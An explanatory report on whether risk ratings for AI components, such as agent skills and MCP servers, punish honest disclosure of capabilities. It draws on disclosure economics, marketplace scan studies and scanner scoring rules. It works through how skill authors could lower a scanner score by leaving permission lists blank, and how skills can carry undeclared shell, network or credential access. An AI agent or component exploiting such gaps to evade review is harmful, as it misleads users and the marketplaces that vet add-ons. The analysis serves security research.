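# Do Risk Ratings Punish Honest Disclosure of AI Capabilities?

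## How a rating built on self-declaration works and when silence pays

A disclosure-based rating is a grade, score or danger level that depends at least partly on what the rated party says about itself. AI has led to new ratings of this kind. A company that builds an AI assistant usually assembles it from parts other people made, such as a language model, add-ons that let the model read files or send email, and connections to outside databases. Whoever chooses those parts wants to know how much damage each could do. Reading the code or testing the model shows some of this, but testing is slow and outsiders cannot inspect every part, so raters rely on the maker's declaration, its own statement of what a part can do or access.

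Suppose two makers sell add-ons with the same dangerous capability. One declares it and gets a worse grade, while the other omits it and keeps a good one. The omission is under-declaration, whether it is deliberate, careless or due to the form having no word for the capability. If grades work this way, they penalise the careful maker for candour, and other makers may learn to omit capabilities too. Whether they do is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because people leave things out of declarations for many reasons unrelated to grades.

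Declarations about AI come mainly in three forms. A permission list states what an add-on needs, such as access to a folder, a network connection or the right to run commands. A model card, which a developer publishes with a model, describes the model's intended uses, the tests the developer ran and the known limits. A dangerous-capability report is a developer's account of whether its own model could do things like help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts how the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and restricted access to the model. Developers often tie such reports to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards,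 so a developer that reports a crossed threshold creates more work for itself.

Some of these documents are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone with an add-on's code can compare it with the permission list. Checking a model card means repeating the tests, which takes access and money. A capability report is even harder to check, since the model may be unreleased and a low score may only mean weak elicitation, where testers did too little to bring out the model's best performance.

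### Capability, exposure and threat

Much confusion about these ratings comes from treating three separate properties of a component as one. A capability is something the component can do, such as deleting files or writing working attack code. Exposure is how much harm it could do given what it can reach, whatever its maker intends. Threat is evidence that someone meant it to do harm.

A backup tool that reads every file on a computer and copies it to a server has high exposure but ordinarily poses no threat. A calculator add-on that secretly forwards one saved password to a stranger has far less exposure but is plainly a threat. Capability is also distinct from exposure. A model that writes attack code can do very little harm inside a sealed test machine, but a great deal with a live internet connection and a company's passwords.

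An honest declaration is evidence about capability and, through capability, about exposure, but not evidence of threat. If anything, it suggests less threat, since a thief has more reason than a backup company to leave network access off the list. When a rating adds everything into one number, a buyer who sees 62 out of 100 cannot tell whether the reviewer found a powerful tool or a suspicious one.

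A rating can reasonably take points off for exposure, because a buyer with sensitive files should, other things equal, prefer a tool that can reach fewer of them. But the rating is flawed if a tool scores better than another with the same reach because its maker didn't disclose it.

### The arithmetic of silence

Five quantities decide whether keeping quiet pays:

- L is the number of points a maker loses by declaring a capability.
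- B is the credit it earns for declaring.
- U is the number of points the rater deducts when the maker declares nothing.
- q is the chance that someone finds the omission.
- M is the extra penalty if they do.

An honest maker loses L and gets back B. A silent maker loses U if nobody finds the omission, which happens with probability 1 − q. If somebody does find it, the rater charges the full L after all and adds M. Silence therefore pays when

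(1 − q)U + q(L + M) < L − B.

If L = 30, B = 5, q = 0.2 and M = 20, a maker who declares honestly loses 30 − 5 = 25 points. If the rater deducts nothing for a blank (U = 0), a maker who stays silent loses 0.2 × (30 + 20) = 10 points on average, so one who cares only about the grade stays silent. If U is 25, staying silent loses 0.8 × 25 + 10 = 30 points on average, more than the 25 lost by declaring, so the same maker declares.

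Other changes would also have tipped the balance, though some would have had to be large. The break-even points below come from changing one quantity at a time, starting from the case where U is zero.

| Quantity changed | Starting value | Value at which silence and honesty cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| L, loss from declaring | 30 | 11.25 |
| B, credit for declaring | 5 | 20 |
| U, deduction for a blank | 0 | 18.75 |
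| q, chance of discovery | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| M, extra penalty | 20 | 95 |

A rater sets L, B and U in its own rules and can change them quickly. It can lower L with a deduction limit, a maximum on the points deducted for a declared capability, although a tight limit makes a far-reaching tool look nearly as safe as a modest one. It can also raise L without noticing if it uses a severity cap, a rule that the overall grade cannot exceed a set level once there is a finding of a given severity. A single declared item may then lower the grade by much more than its listed deduction. Raising B has the same drawback as lowering L if the credit goes into the danger grade. One way to avoid this is to use a transparency score, which separately measures how fully a maker has described a component. The rater can raise U by adopting a pessimistic default, a rule that assumes the dangerous case for any undeclared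 property.

The chance of discovery, q, rises only when someone checks the component. An assessor can draw up an independent profile, which lists capabilities found by examining the component rather than reading its maker's statement. This takes little effort for a short script and a lot for a large model. The rulebook also sets M, but how well M deters a maker depends on what the maker has to lose. Someone who can withdraw an add-on and list it again under a new name will not worry much about 95 points.

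Part of L is also outside any rater's control. Customers may avoid a product with an alarming declaration, a government may intervene, or a competitor may learn something useful. If those losses are large, makers may keep quiet even if the rater cuts its own deduction to zero.

If U equals L − B, silence can never beat honesty, whatever the value of q, because the silent maker loses at least as much as the honest one when nobody finds the omission and more when somebody does. That is why U = 25 works in the example. This pessimistic default would be a complete solution if leaving a blank were the only way to conceal a capability, but a maker can also write "no network access" on the form. If the rater accepts that denial without checking it, the deduction for a blank never applies, the expected loss falls back to 10 points, and lying beats honesty. A pessimistic default therefore needs either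 a check on denials or a penalty for false ones that is much heavier than 20 points. A maker whose component lacks the capability also needs some way to prove it, or it loses the 25 points too.

### Why silence ought to unravel

Economists studied a closely related problem around 1980 and found that staying silent may not pay. Suppose five makers each know the true danger of their own component, and the dangers are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points, where lower is better. Buyers know these five values but not which maker has which, and they can check any statement for free. If every maker stayed silent, buyers would rate each component at the average, 30. The makers at 10 and 20 therefore gain by disclosing. Buyers then rate the remaining three at their average, 40, which gives the maker at 30 a reason to disclose. That leaves 40 and 50, with an average of 45, so the maker at 40 discloses too.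 The maker at 50 gains nothing by staying silent, because buyers can work out its danger by elimination.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made this unravelling argument for a seller with no competitors to expose it, where one might expect concealment to be easiest. In the example, a monopolist sells boxes that could each hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller may not lie but may be as vague as it likes. If it labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller prints the true number.

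Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with what he called a persuasion game. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them, but may not misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each missing result is no better than the worst one reported. A reader of a model card that lists six of sixty possible test results could make the same assumption.

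Sceptical readers supply U in the formula without any action by the rater, because they mark a silent component down as far as the worst component on the market. L alone does not undermine the argument either. Makers at 20, 30 and 40 all declare bad news and accept a worse grade than the maker at 10, because silence would have hurt them more.

Grossman concluded from this that where buyers can easily check claims, a law against lying is enough, and also requiring disclosure by law adds nothing. This conclusion depends on several assumptions, at least one of which is false for most AI declarations.

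### Where the argument fails

The process continues only if declaring carries almost no burden beyond the bad news itself. Suppose staff time or lost secrets make declaring as bad for each of the five makers as 8 extra points. The makers at 10, 20 and 30 still do better by declaring. The maker at 40 would end up with the equivalent of 48 if it declared and 45 if it stayed in the silent pair, so it stays silent and the process stops. In AI, the burden may come more from a competitor's reaction than from paperwork. Ding has modelled laboratories that can publish a verified warning about a dangerous capability. A rival may take the warning as a sign of progress and speed up. The laboratories furthest ahead have the most to lose from that, and in the model they withhold their findings more often.

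Buyers must also be able to check what they read. Grossman's example is a doctor who announces, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify because "best" is undefined. If all statements are like that, good and bad sellers get the same price. Grossman found that if buyers can observe a failure afterwards, the seller can offer a warranty against it, and a seller who refuses to offer a full one reveals that its quality is low. A car maker need not prove that its welding is sound if it will pay for breakdowns. M works somewhat like a warranty, because the maker stakes something on its declaration being complete. But it works only if an omission eventually comes to light, and the omission of a capability that nobody ever uses may never be discovered.

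A subtler problem is that the maker may not know the answer. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why company managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without helping any competitor. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) restates the explanation, which is that sellers sometimes have no information and cannot prove that they have none. Buyers then cannot tell why a seller is silent, so sellers with bad news can pass as sellers with no news.

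The effect is large even in a small example. Suppose there are ten makers, two at each of the five danger levels, and at each level one has tested its component and the other has not. The five untested makers stay silent because they have nothing to declare, and their average danger is 30. If the tested makers at 40 and 50 also stay silent, the group's average rises to 240 divided by 7, or about 34, and both get a better rating than they would by declaring. The tested maker at 30 still prefers to declare, so the silent group stays at seven. Readers then treat a component with a danger of 50 as if it were 34, which is the right estimate given what they can observe.

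Raising q or M can reduce disclosure, as it does in Dye's 2017 model. There, a seller who hides an estimate may have to pay the buyers a multiple of what they overpaid, and sellers disclose less when damages are heavier or detection is better. This is probably because the damages go to the buyers, who will pay more for an asset sold without disclosure if they expect compensation for whatever the seller hid. A rating penalty that only removes points from the maker compensates nobody, so the result probably does not apply to most ratings. It could apply to a marketplace that refunds customers who bought a misdescribed add-on.

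### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Requiring makers to disclose whatever they know gives them a reason not to find out more, though it is an obvious remedy if they use ignorance as an excuse.

Suppose a component's danger is equally likely to be 10 or 50, and half of all makers test it. If makers may stay silent, the silent group consists of those who didn't test and those who tested and found 50, so readers rate silent makers at about 37. A maker who tests is rated 10 half the time and 37 the other half, an average of about 23, while a maker who never tests is rated 37. Testing therefore lowers a maker's expected rating by about 13 points. If makers must disclose their results, only those who didn't test are silent, so readers rate them at 30. Testing then leads to a rating of 10 or 50, which also averages 30, so the maker gains nothing by testing.

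Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analysed this trade-off for firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. In their model, a test still has value under mandatory disclosure because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price, but firms test less because they can't hide a bad result. Buyers don't see unfavourable results when disclosure is voluntary, but they miss some favourable ones when it is mandatory because fewer firms test. Either rule can be better for society. The choice doesn't matter under strict liability, where firms pay for all harm regardless of how careful they were, because buyers who are always compensated don't need the information.

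An earlier paper, Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), gave stronger support to mandatory disclosure. It concluded that people have too much incentive to acquire information before a sale when they are free to keep silent, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. Bar-Gill and Porat replied in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2017) that this depends on sellers and buyers starting out equally informed. Owners often know more about their assets even before they investigate, and in that case a duty to disclose no longer produces the ideal outcome. Developers of AI models surely know more than their customers before any formal test, so the reply seems the better guide here, though it does not show that a duty to disclose is worse than letting developers keep silent.

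A regulator could order the tests itself, and Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would be the right rule if the regulator could do this perfectly. In practice such orders are narrow. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test fire resistance for 30 minutes but not for longer. A rater can also encourage testing by assuming the worst about untested components. If an untested component scores 50, a test that leads to a score of 10 or 50 lowers the score by 20 points on average, even when the maker must publish the result. However, small makers who cannot afford the test get the worst grade whatever they have built.

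### Readers who trust silence too much

All of this assumes that readers reason about silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested that assumption in a simple laboratory game. A sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or its absence. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing information, at least when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses.

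In the example with five makers, readers who never revise their first estimate keep treating a silent component as a 30. The makers at 10 and 20 declare, the one at 30 has no reason to, and those at 40 and 50 benefit from staying silent. The detail about feedback is worrying for AI ratings because someone who installs an add-on with a short permission list will usually never learn what it could have done, and so has little chance to become more suspicious of the next one.

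Requiring disclosure does not fully solve this problem. In another experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose a complicated one over half the time, and most of this obfuscation was profitable. Receivers understood why a sender might complicate a report but were overconfident in their ability to see through it. A pessimistic default that applies only to blanks would miss this kind of concealment, because the sender has filled in every field truthfully.

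### When an omission counts as evidence of punishment

The same gap in a declaration can therefore have different causes. A maker who never tested for a capability, or whose form has no box for it, will under-declare under any scoring rule. An inaccurate declaration is evidence that a rating punishes honesty only if declaring the capability would have hurt the maker and the maker left it out for that reason.

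The disadvantage of declaring a capability is often easy to establish. If the rulebook is published, anyone can compute the grade with the capability declared and again with it left out. Disadvantages outside the rulebook, such as lost customers or new legal duties, take more research to establish, but there is usually some evidence of them.

It is harder to show that developers omit capabilities because of the deduction. Researchers have measured under-declaration in agent skills, the packages of instructions and code that an AI agent loads for a particular task, but a count of omissions doesn't explain why the lists are incomplete. Comparing omission rates for different capabilities helps. In a hypothetical catalogue, 30 percent of add-ons with network access fail to declare it. If 30 percent also fail to declare some harmless capability that carries no deduction, the most likely explanation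 is that developers fill in forms carelessly. If only 5 percent omit the harmless one, the deduction becomes a serious possible cause, though network access might also be harder to describe or easier to overlook.

A developer can respond to a penalty for disclosure without planning to deceive anyone. A busy developer might fill in the boxes that help its rating and never get round to the ones that hurt it. Others may declare everything despite the penalty, out of habit, professional pride or fear of discovery. The rating can then be unfair to them without making any declaration less accurate.

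The best evidence that a deduction discourages disclosure comes from a change in the rules. If a rater halves its deduction for network access, and declarations of network access then rise while other declarations stay level, the old deduction was probably keeping some network access from being declared.

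## Agent skills: permission lists that understate what is installed

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, open files and use online services for someone. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that the agent follows for one kind of task. The only required file, SKILL.md, has a short header with a name and description, followed by ordinary prose. A skill for PDF files might explain when to extract a table and include the Python script that does it. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard two months later, and several dozen agent products now accept it.

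The agent loads a skill in stages. At startup it has only the name and description of each installed skill. When a request seems to call for one, it reads the full instructions, and if they refer to a script, it runs the script and receives the output without reading the code. It does all this with its existing access, which often includes the user's files, saved passwords and network connection. Users approve a skill once, when they install it. That approval covers every later session, and Li and colleagues point out that it also covers later versions, even if the skill's author has rewritten the instructions.

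Much of a skill's power comes from its written instructions, which someone who reviews only the code will miss. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) gives the example of a script that only lists files nobody has updated for a year, accompanied by instructions to remove any file that looks unused. The script is harmless, but the agent may delete something the user still needs.

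### The allowed-tools field

The header can include an optional allowed-tools field, which looks like a phone app's permission list. The specification's example, which Willison (2025) quoted soon after publication, lists a file-reading tool and two command-line programs. The specification labels the field experimental and allows support to vary between agents.

In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, including a tool in a skill's permission list lets the agent use it without asking for confirmation. Tools missing from the list remain available, so unlike a phone's permission list, it restricts nothing. Other software may ignore the list, as Anthropic's own kit for building agents does, according to Li and colleagues.

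This makes honesty harder to judge. Listing everything a skill can do describes it accurately but switches off the user's confirmation prompts. An author who leaves the command line off the list keeps the prompt in place, which is the more cautious choice, so some of what looks like under-declaration in this field may be good practice.

The field also has no term for reading passwords or environment variables, the settings (often including secret keys) that an operating system passes to programs. An author can mention these needs in a free-text compatibility note, but software can't reliably check the note against the code.

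### What the lists leave out

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared skills' permission lists with what the skills could do. In July and August 2026, they scanned 6,309 listings, 3,947 from the marketplace skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub, a marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw. They favoured moderately popular skills because others already scrutinise the most popular ones, and skills that nobody installs pose no danger.

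The scan had two phases. In the static phase, a language model read every file in each skill and recorded each capability it found evidence of. In the sandbox phase, an agent ran all but three of the skills in an isolated environment that logged processes, tool calls and network traffic, and a model from a different company assessed most of the logs. Earlier studies had run only skills that already looked suspicious. Pandey and colleagues did not filter this way because they also wanted to know what innocent skills can do.

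Half the listings showed evidence that they could run arbitrary shell commands on the user's machine. About a third could read files, slightly fewer could write files or send data over a network, and 13 percent could reach passwords or other credentials. Only about one listing in twelve used a shell in the sandbox, but a single session runs few of a skill's functions, so the comparison with the declared lists uses the results of the static phase.

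Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, 770 declared anything in allowed-tools. Across all listings, 4,431 had at least one capability that Pandey and colleagues class as elevated, so at least 3,661 of those had no readable list. Blank fields therefore account for much more of the underreporting than inaccurate ones.

For the 770 skills that declared something, the comparison covered the five classes of capability that can appear in both the field and the scan results. It left out credentials and environment variables because including them would have made every skill that uses them look under-declared.

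| Result | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| List matches the skill | 166 | 22% |
| List only leaves things out | 300 | 39% |
| List only includes things the skill does not use | 147 | 19% |
| List does both | 157 | 20% |

Pandey and colleagues report that 59 percent of listings under-declare permissions, 39 percent over-declare them and 22 percent match. These add up to 120 percent because the 157 listings in the bottom row do both. For example, a skill would do both if it ran shell commands and never read files, but listed only file reading.

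The average combines very different rates across the marketplaces. On ClawHub, 17.7 percent of readable listings declared something, and 88 percent of those declarations left something out. On skillsmp, 9.9 percent declared something, and 31 percent of those declarations left something out. ClawHub therefore accounted for about three quarters of all under-declared lists.

Shell commands and network access were the capabilities most often missing from permission lists, while file reading was the one most often listed unnecessarily. Pandey and colleagues suggest that skill authors over-request capabilities they can name concretely and overlook more diffuse ones. Some may also have thought that listing the shell covered network access, since shell commands can send data over the network. The sandbox logs showed a similar pattern to the static phase. Of the 91 skills that declared permissions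 and exercised a comparable capability, 54 used one they had not listed.

These figures depend heavily on one scanner. A model produced the capability labels, and if it infers shell access too readily, the figures will overstate under-declaration and understate over-declaration. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 listings, 84 percent received the same verdict on malice, but that figure does not cover the permission comparison. One publisher accounts for 266 listings, so a few publishers' habits may strongly affect the results. Three of the paper's five authors work for Metano Labs, which built and runs the scanner. No outside party has evaluated the scanner, and the company has not released the skills, the scan reports or the scoring rubric.

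### Why phone apps asked for too much

Pandey and colleagues note that earlier research on Android apps, browser extensions and voice assistants found the opposite error, with developers typically requesting more permissions than they needed. This happened because those systems enforced permissions. An unnecessary request broke nothing, but an Android app that had not asked to read the user's contacts could not read them, so its developer would discover the omission as soon as that feature failed. In the incentive formula from the first section, the chance of discovering an omission was close to one and the penalty was a broken product.

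ChatGPT plugins, an earlier way to extend a language model, worked more like phone apps. Li and colleagues explain that a plugin could perform only the operations declared in its manifest file, and that OpenAI reviewed plugins before publishing them. A skill with an incomplete permission list still works, and at worst the user sees an extra prompt.

The contrast is less clear for voice assistants. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 Amazon Alexa skills that found incomplete permission disclosure. Still, the lack of enforcement and the missing vocabulary would together produce many incomplete lists even if no marketplace issued ratings.

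### What a permission list does to the score

Any penalty for declaring capabilities should show up in the scanners that marketplaces run. ClawHub uses several, and the published rules of one, NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, are detailed enough to calculate how a declaration affects a skill's score. SkillSpector adds points for each problem it finds, from 5 for low severity to 50 for critical, and multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. A score of up to 20 counts as safe, 21 to 50 calls for caution, and above 50 SkillSpector recommends not installing the skill.

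Four of SkillSpector's checks concern permissions. It adds 25 points if the code uses a capability missing from the declared list, 10 if the code has detectable capabilities but there is no list, 10 for a wildcard such as "all", and 5 for a declared permission that the code never uses.

For example, a skill whose script runs an external command (25 points) and sends data to a web address (10 points) gets 35 points from its code, even if its author doesn't declare either action. The permission list determines the rest of the score, as shown in the table, which applies the multiplier to the total.

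| Permission list | Points added for the list | Final score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 45.5 | Caution |
| Complete, plus one unused permission | 5 | 52 | Do not install |
| Blank | 10 | 58.5 | Do not install |
| Leaves out network access | 25 | 78 | Do not install |

A complete and accurate list scores best in SkillSpector, but authors who try to disclose and miss something are penalized more than those who leave the list blank. For an author who isn't sure of having caught everything, filling in the list gives a better expected score only if the chance of an omission is below 40 percent. At 40 percent, the expected penalty for an omission (0.4 × 25) equals the penalty of 10 for a blank list. If the chance is anywhere near the 59 percent that Pandey and colleagues measured, leaving the list blank is better on average.

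The sums are approximate. NVIDIA's sample report gives 78 to a skill with a script and two high-severity problems, but the published points add up to 65. SkillSpector also checks for a field called "permissions", which NVIDIA's rules do not equate with allowed-tools, so an author may fill in one list and be penalised for lacking the other. For an under-declared capability, NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* advises updating the permissions or removing the behaviour, and either would remove the 25 points.

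ClawHub's own review also favours disclosure. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* advises publishers to declare the permissions and environment variables they need to reduce false positives, which also gives them a place outside allowed-tools to mention credentials. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* tells reviewers to ask whether a skill's power is "expected, disclosed, and proportionate". For example, ClawHub's *Skill Security Scanner* describes a scanner with disclosed file reading and network fetching as reasonable to install. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) rated another scanner suspicious in March 2026, partly because its author had not declared the software it needed to run, even though the code matched its purpose and appeared non-malicious.

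ClawHub gives a "Pass" only if it finds no issue above low risk, so a skill that publishes posts from a user's account may still get "Review" even if its author openly describes that capability. Omitting the capability from the description would help only if reviewers couldn't find it in the files. Ratings could therefore penalize honesty where the declaration is the main evidence, for instance if a skill passes its data to a remote service whose workings nobody else can inspect.

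Some scanners flag skills for what they declare. Wen and colleagues wrote three skills with harmless scripts for a class exercise, and the scanner Agent Audit flagged two of them for settings stated openly in the header. One setting let the skill act without asking for consent, and the other kept the agent running after a session ended. These settings change what the agent does, however, so hiding them while keeping their effect is harder than leaving a box blank. Koc and colleagues report that ClawHub also rated a browser automation skill "malicious" when it openly advertised ways to get around bot detection. Openness about the skill's purpose probably contributed to the bad rating, though a marketplace has good reason to refuse such a tool.

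### Whether scores explain the omissions

None of this shows that skill authors leave capabilities out to protect a score. Pandey and colleagues did not ask authors for their reasons or compare permission lists from before and after a change in the scoring rules.

The omissions are compatible with risk ratings deterring disclosure. SkillSpector rates running external commands as a high-severity finding, and authors left shell commands out while over-declaring file reading, which sounds more innocent. But shell access is also harder to describe fully than file reading, and a cautious author has a reason to keep the confirmation prompt for shell commands. The comparison cannot separate these explanations.

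Comparing the two marketplaces doesn't help much either. ClawHub's scanners reward a complete list, so its lists should be the more complete if skill authors knew about the scores and responded to them, but they were less complete. A smaller share of ClawHub's skills consist only of prose guidance, so their authors also have more to leave out. It isn't clear which marketplace checks more strictly. Pandey and colleagues found no documented mandatory review before publication on ClawHub, while Koc and colleagues describe a verification step that every skill passes through before it appears in the catalogue.

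*Trust No Skill*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, provides the most direct evidence on motive. The researchers compared declared and actual behaviour for all 49,943 skills then in the OpenClaw registry. They counted prose descriptions as well as permission lists as declarations, and still found a mismatch in 80 percent of skills. They sorted 163,754 mismatches by likely cause, using fixed rules for about two thirds and a language model for the rest. They attributed 81.1 percent to developer oversight, mainly documentation errors, and 18.9 percent to hostile intent.

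Unit 42 judged 56 percent of mismatches involving credentials to be hostile, compared with 37 percent for network access and 12 percent for running programs. Undeclared access to credentials is therefore a much stronger warning sign than undeclared running of programs. But these classifications cannot show whether risk ratings influence what developers declare, because a developer who omits a permission to look safer would leave the same files as one who forgot it, and would presumably be classed as careless.

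### How far scanners agree

A deterrent also works better if authors can predict it, but scanners often disagree. Koc and colleagues, who all work for NVIDIA or the OpenClaw Foundation, compared three scanners on 67,453 skill versions from ClawHub in May 2026. They used SkillSpector, VirusTotal, which combines the results of about seventy antivirus engines, and a third scanner that searched for dangerous patterns in code and text.

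Between them, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9 percent of these were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged only 468 skills, or 0.69 percent of the collection. For any pair of scanners, both flagged at most 10.4 percent of the skills that either flagged, which is only slightly more overlap than chance would produce.

The scanners disagree mostly because VirusTotal looks for known malware, whereas SkillSpector looks for excessive authority and poor disclosure. ClawHub's final verdict was "malicious" for 206 skills, of which VirusTotal had flagged 72.8 percent and SkillSpector 6.8 percent. Among the 25,504 skills with a "suspicious" verdict, SkillSpector had flagged 75.3 percent and VirusTotal 12.7 percent. A language model produced these verdicts with the scanners' results in its input, so they are not ground truth.

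SkillSpector also flagged 32.7 percent of the skills that ClawHub judged clean. Two of these scored the maximum of 100, well above the level at which SkillSpector recommends against installing. One openly copies meeting notes to the user's computer, and the other handles health data and the tokens that give access to it. Koc and colleagues defend both the high scores and the clean verdicts, because the score describes the access a user accepts, while the verdict concerns wrongdoing.

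They also argue that openly disclosed data flows fare well, because more clean skills (1,196) than suspicious ones (996) carried warnings about data leaving the machine. But clean skills are far more numerous, and a smaller share of them carried the warning (2.9 percent, against 3.9 percent of suspicious skills), so the counts are weak evidence that disclosure helped.

### One score for power and malice

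Pandey and colleagues scored exposure and threat separately, which makes it possible to see what a combined score would do.

| Exposure | Judged benign | Judged suspicious | Judged malicious | All skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 561 | 34 | 154 | 749 |
| High | 745 | 75 | 52 | 872 |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 0 | 1,030 |
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0 | 3,658 |

Suppose a marketplace gave each skill 0, 10, 20 or 30 risk points for exposure and added 0, 10 or 20 for threat. The 561 benign skills with critical exposure would get 30 points, the same as the 75 suspicious skills with high exposure. They would be rated riskier than the 23 suspicious skills with medium exposure, which would get 20. Different weights would produce different ties, but any rule that hides every skill with high or critical exposure would hide 315 of the 338 flagged skills along with 1,306 benign ones.

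A rule based only on capabilities has the same effect. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked 1,520 ClawHub skills for ten risky combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data out. Only 651 passed, and the researchers stress that failing is not a sign of malicious intent.

Exposure partly predicts threat. In the table, a quarter of the skills with critical exposure were suspicious or malicious, against 15 percent of those with high exposure, 2 percent with medium and none with low. A reviewer with little time is therefore right to start with the powerful ones. But if the marketplace also counts exposure in a grade for trustworthiness, a harmless backup tool gets a worse grade because other skills with similar exposure are malware.

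The argument assumes that the benign skills really are benign. Pandey and colleagues had reviewers read a random sample of 140 of them in full. The reviewers found no missed threats, so the miss rate is probably no more than about 2.1 percent. But most benign skills have low exposure, so a random sample of 140 would include only about 31 with high or critical exposure. Finding no threats among 31 skills is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 9 percent, or nearly 120 of the 1,306, which would still leave the great majority benign.

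### Comparing declarations with code

A marketplace can also check whether a declaration is accurate, separately from how powerful or hostile the skill is. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillProbe*, built an auditing system that does this. It extracts the set of capabilities in a skill's documentation, D, and the set in its code, C. Each capability pairs a resource with a type of access, such as reading a file, so that the system can match different wordings of the same thing. There are four possible results:

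- Match, where D and C are the same.
- Over-declaration, where D contains everything in C and more.
- Under-declaration, where C contains everything in D and more.
- Mixed, where the two overlap but each contains something the other lacks.

The scheme classes a skill as mixed if, for example, it declares file reading and network access but reads files and runs commands. It treats a blank declaration as under-declaration, since any capability is more than none, whereas Pandey and colleagues set blanks aside. The scheme has no category for a skill whose documentation and code have no capabilities in common, which is arguably the worst mismatch.

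The system reports three separate results: malicious patterns, consistency with the documentation, and dangerous combinations with other skills. This lets a user see whether a skill is malicious or just badly documented. But the final verdict combines the results, because one severe finding in any of them is enough to reject the skill.

The verdicts also vary with the auditing model. Guo and colleagues audited the 20 most downloaded ClawHub skills with eight models, and the share that received only conditional approval ranged from 5 percent with GPT-5.2-Codex to 45 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then audited the top 2,500 skills with one model, Nex-N1. They say that more than 90 percent failed a rigorous audit, but 59.8 percent were approved with minor findings and only 30.4 percent received conditional approval.

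If someone has to extract a skill's capabilities to check its permission list, the marketplace could publish the extracted list. Pandey and colleagues propose an independent profile of this kind, in which an assessor would also give the evidence for each capability and any uncertainty. A digital signature would show who issued the profile and which version of the skill it describes. In their made-up example, the profile of a skill that uploads a report lists the shell command, the file it reads, the access token it fetches and the outside service it contacts. Readers learn that the token and the network connection deserve attention together, without any suggestion that the skill's author is dishonest.

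A skill's author would then gain nothing by omitting a capability the assessor can find, and could concentrate on explaining why the skill needs it. Pandey and colleagues have not built or tested the system. In their own scan, at least one of the two phases flagged 3,339 skills for risk, but the two agreed on only 978, which shows how much one method can miss. An assessor would need to combine methods and give authors a way to correct mistakes.

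Binding the profile to a version matters because otherwise a user's approval carries over to whatever the author publishes next. But a skill could still change through the outside software packages it relies on. Of the 2,871 listings that use such packages, 2,830 don't fix the version of at least one, so that package's owner could change what the skill does without touching the files the assessor signed. To cover such changes, the assessor would also have to record the package versions and issue a new profile whenever one changed.

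## MCP servers: severity caps and a separate transparency score

A user can check a skill by reading every file in its folder. MCP servers, another common kind of add-on, are harder to inspect because they may run on their makers' computers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, such as a company database or a calendar. A server is a program that offers tools. The client is the application on the user's side that connects the agent's language model to one or more servers.

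Under the current specification, dated July 2026, the client first requests a server's list of tools (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, and the client sends the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

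All of the client's information about a tool at this point comes from the server's maker. Leaving out the description would make the tool much less useful, because the model uses the description to select when to call it. But the maker can explain what a tool is for and omit what else it does.

### What a missing label means

Since March 2025, makers have also been able to give each tool labels, which the specification calls annotations. The four that concern risk are all optional, and the Model Context Protocol schema, which defines the message format, gives each a default value. The last column of the table shows the honest values for a tool that can run any shell command.

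| Label | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing | Honest value for a shell tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False | False |
| Destructive | It may delete or overwrite things | True | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call has no further effect | False | False |
| Open-world | It may deal with outside parties, such as websites | True | True |

These values are a pessimistic default, and for a shell tool they match the honest answers exactly. A maker who labels a shell tool truthfully gets the same treatment as one who adds no labels. In the notation of the first section, U equals L − B, so the maker gains nothing by either omitting the labels or adding them. Labels are useful mainly to makers of milder tools, because a client may skip the confirmation prompt for a tool marked read-only.

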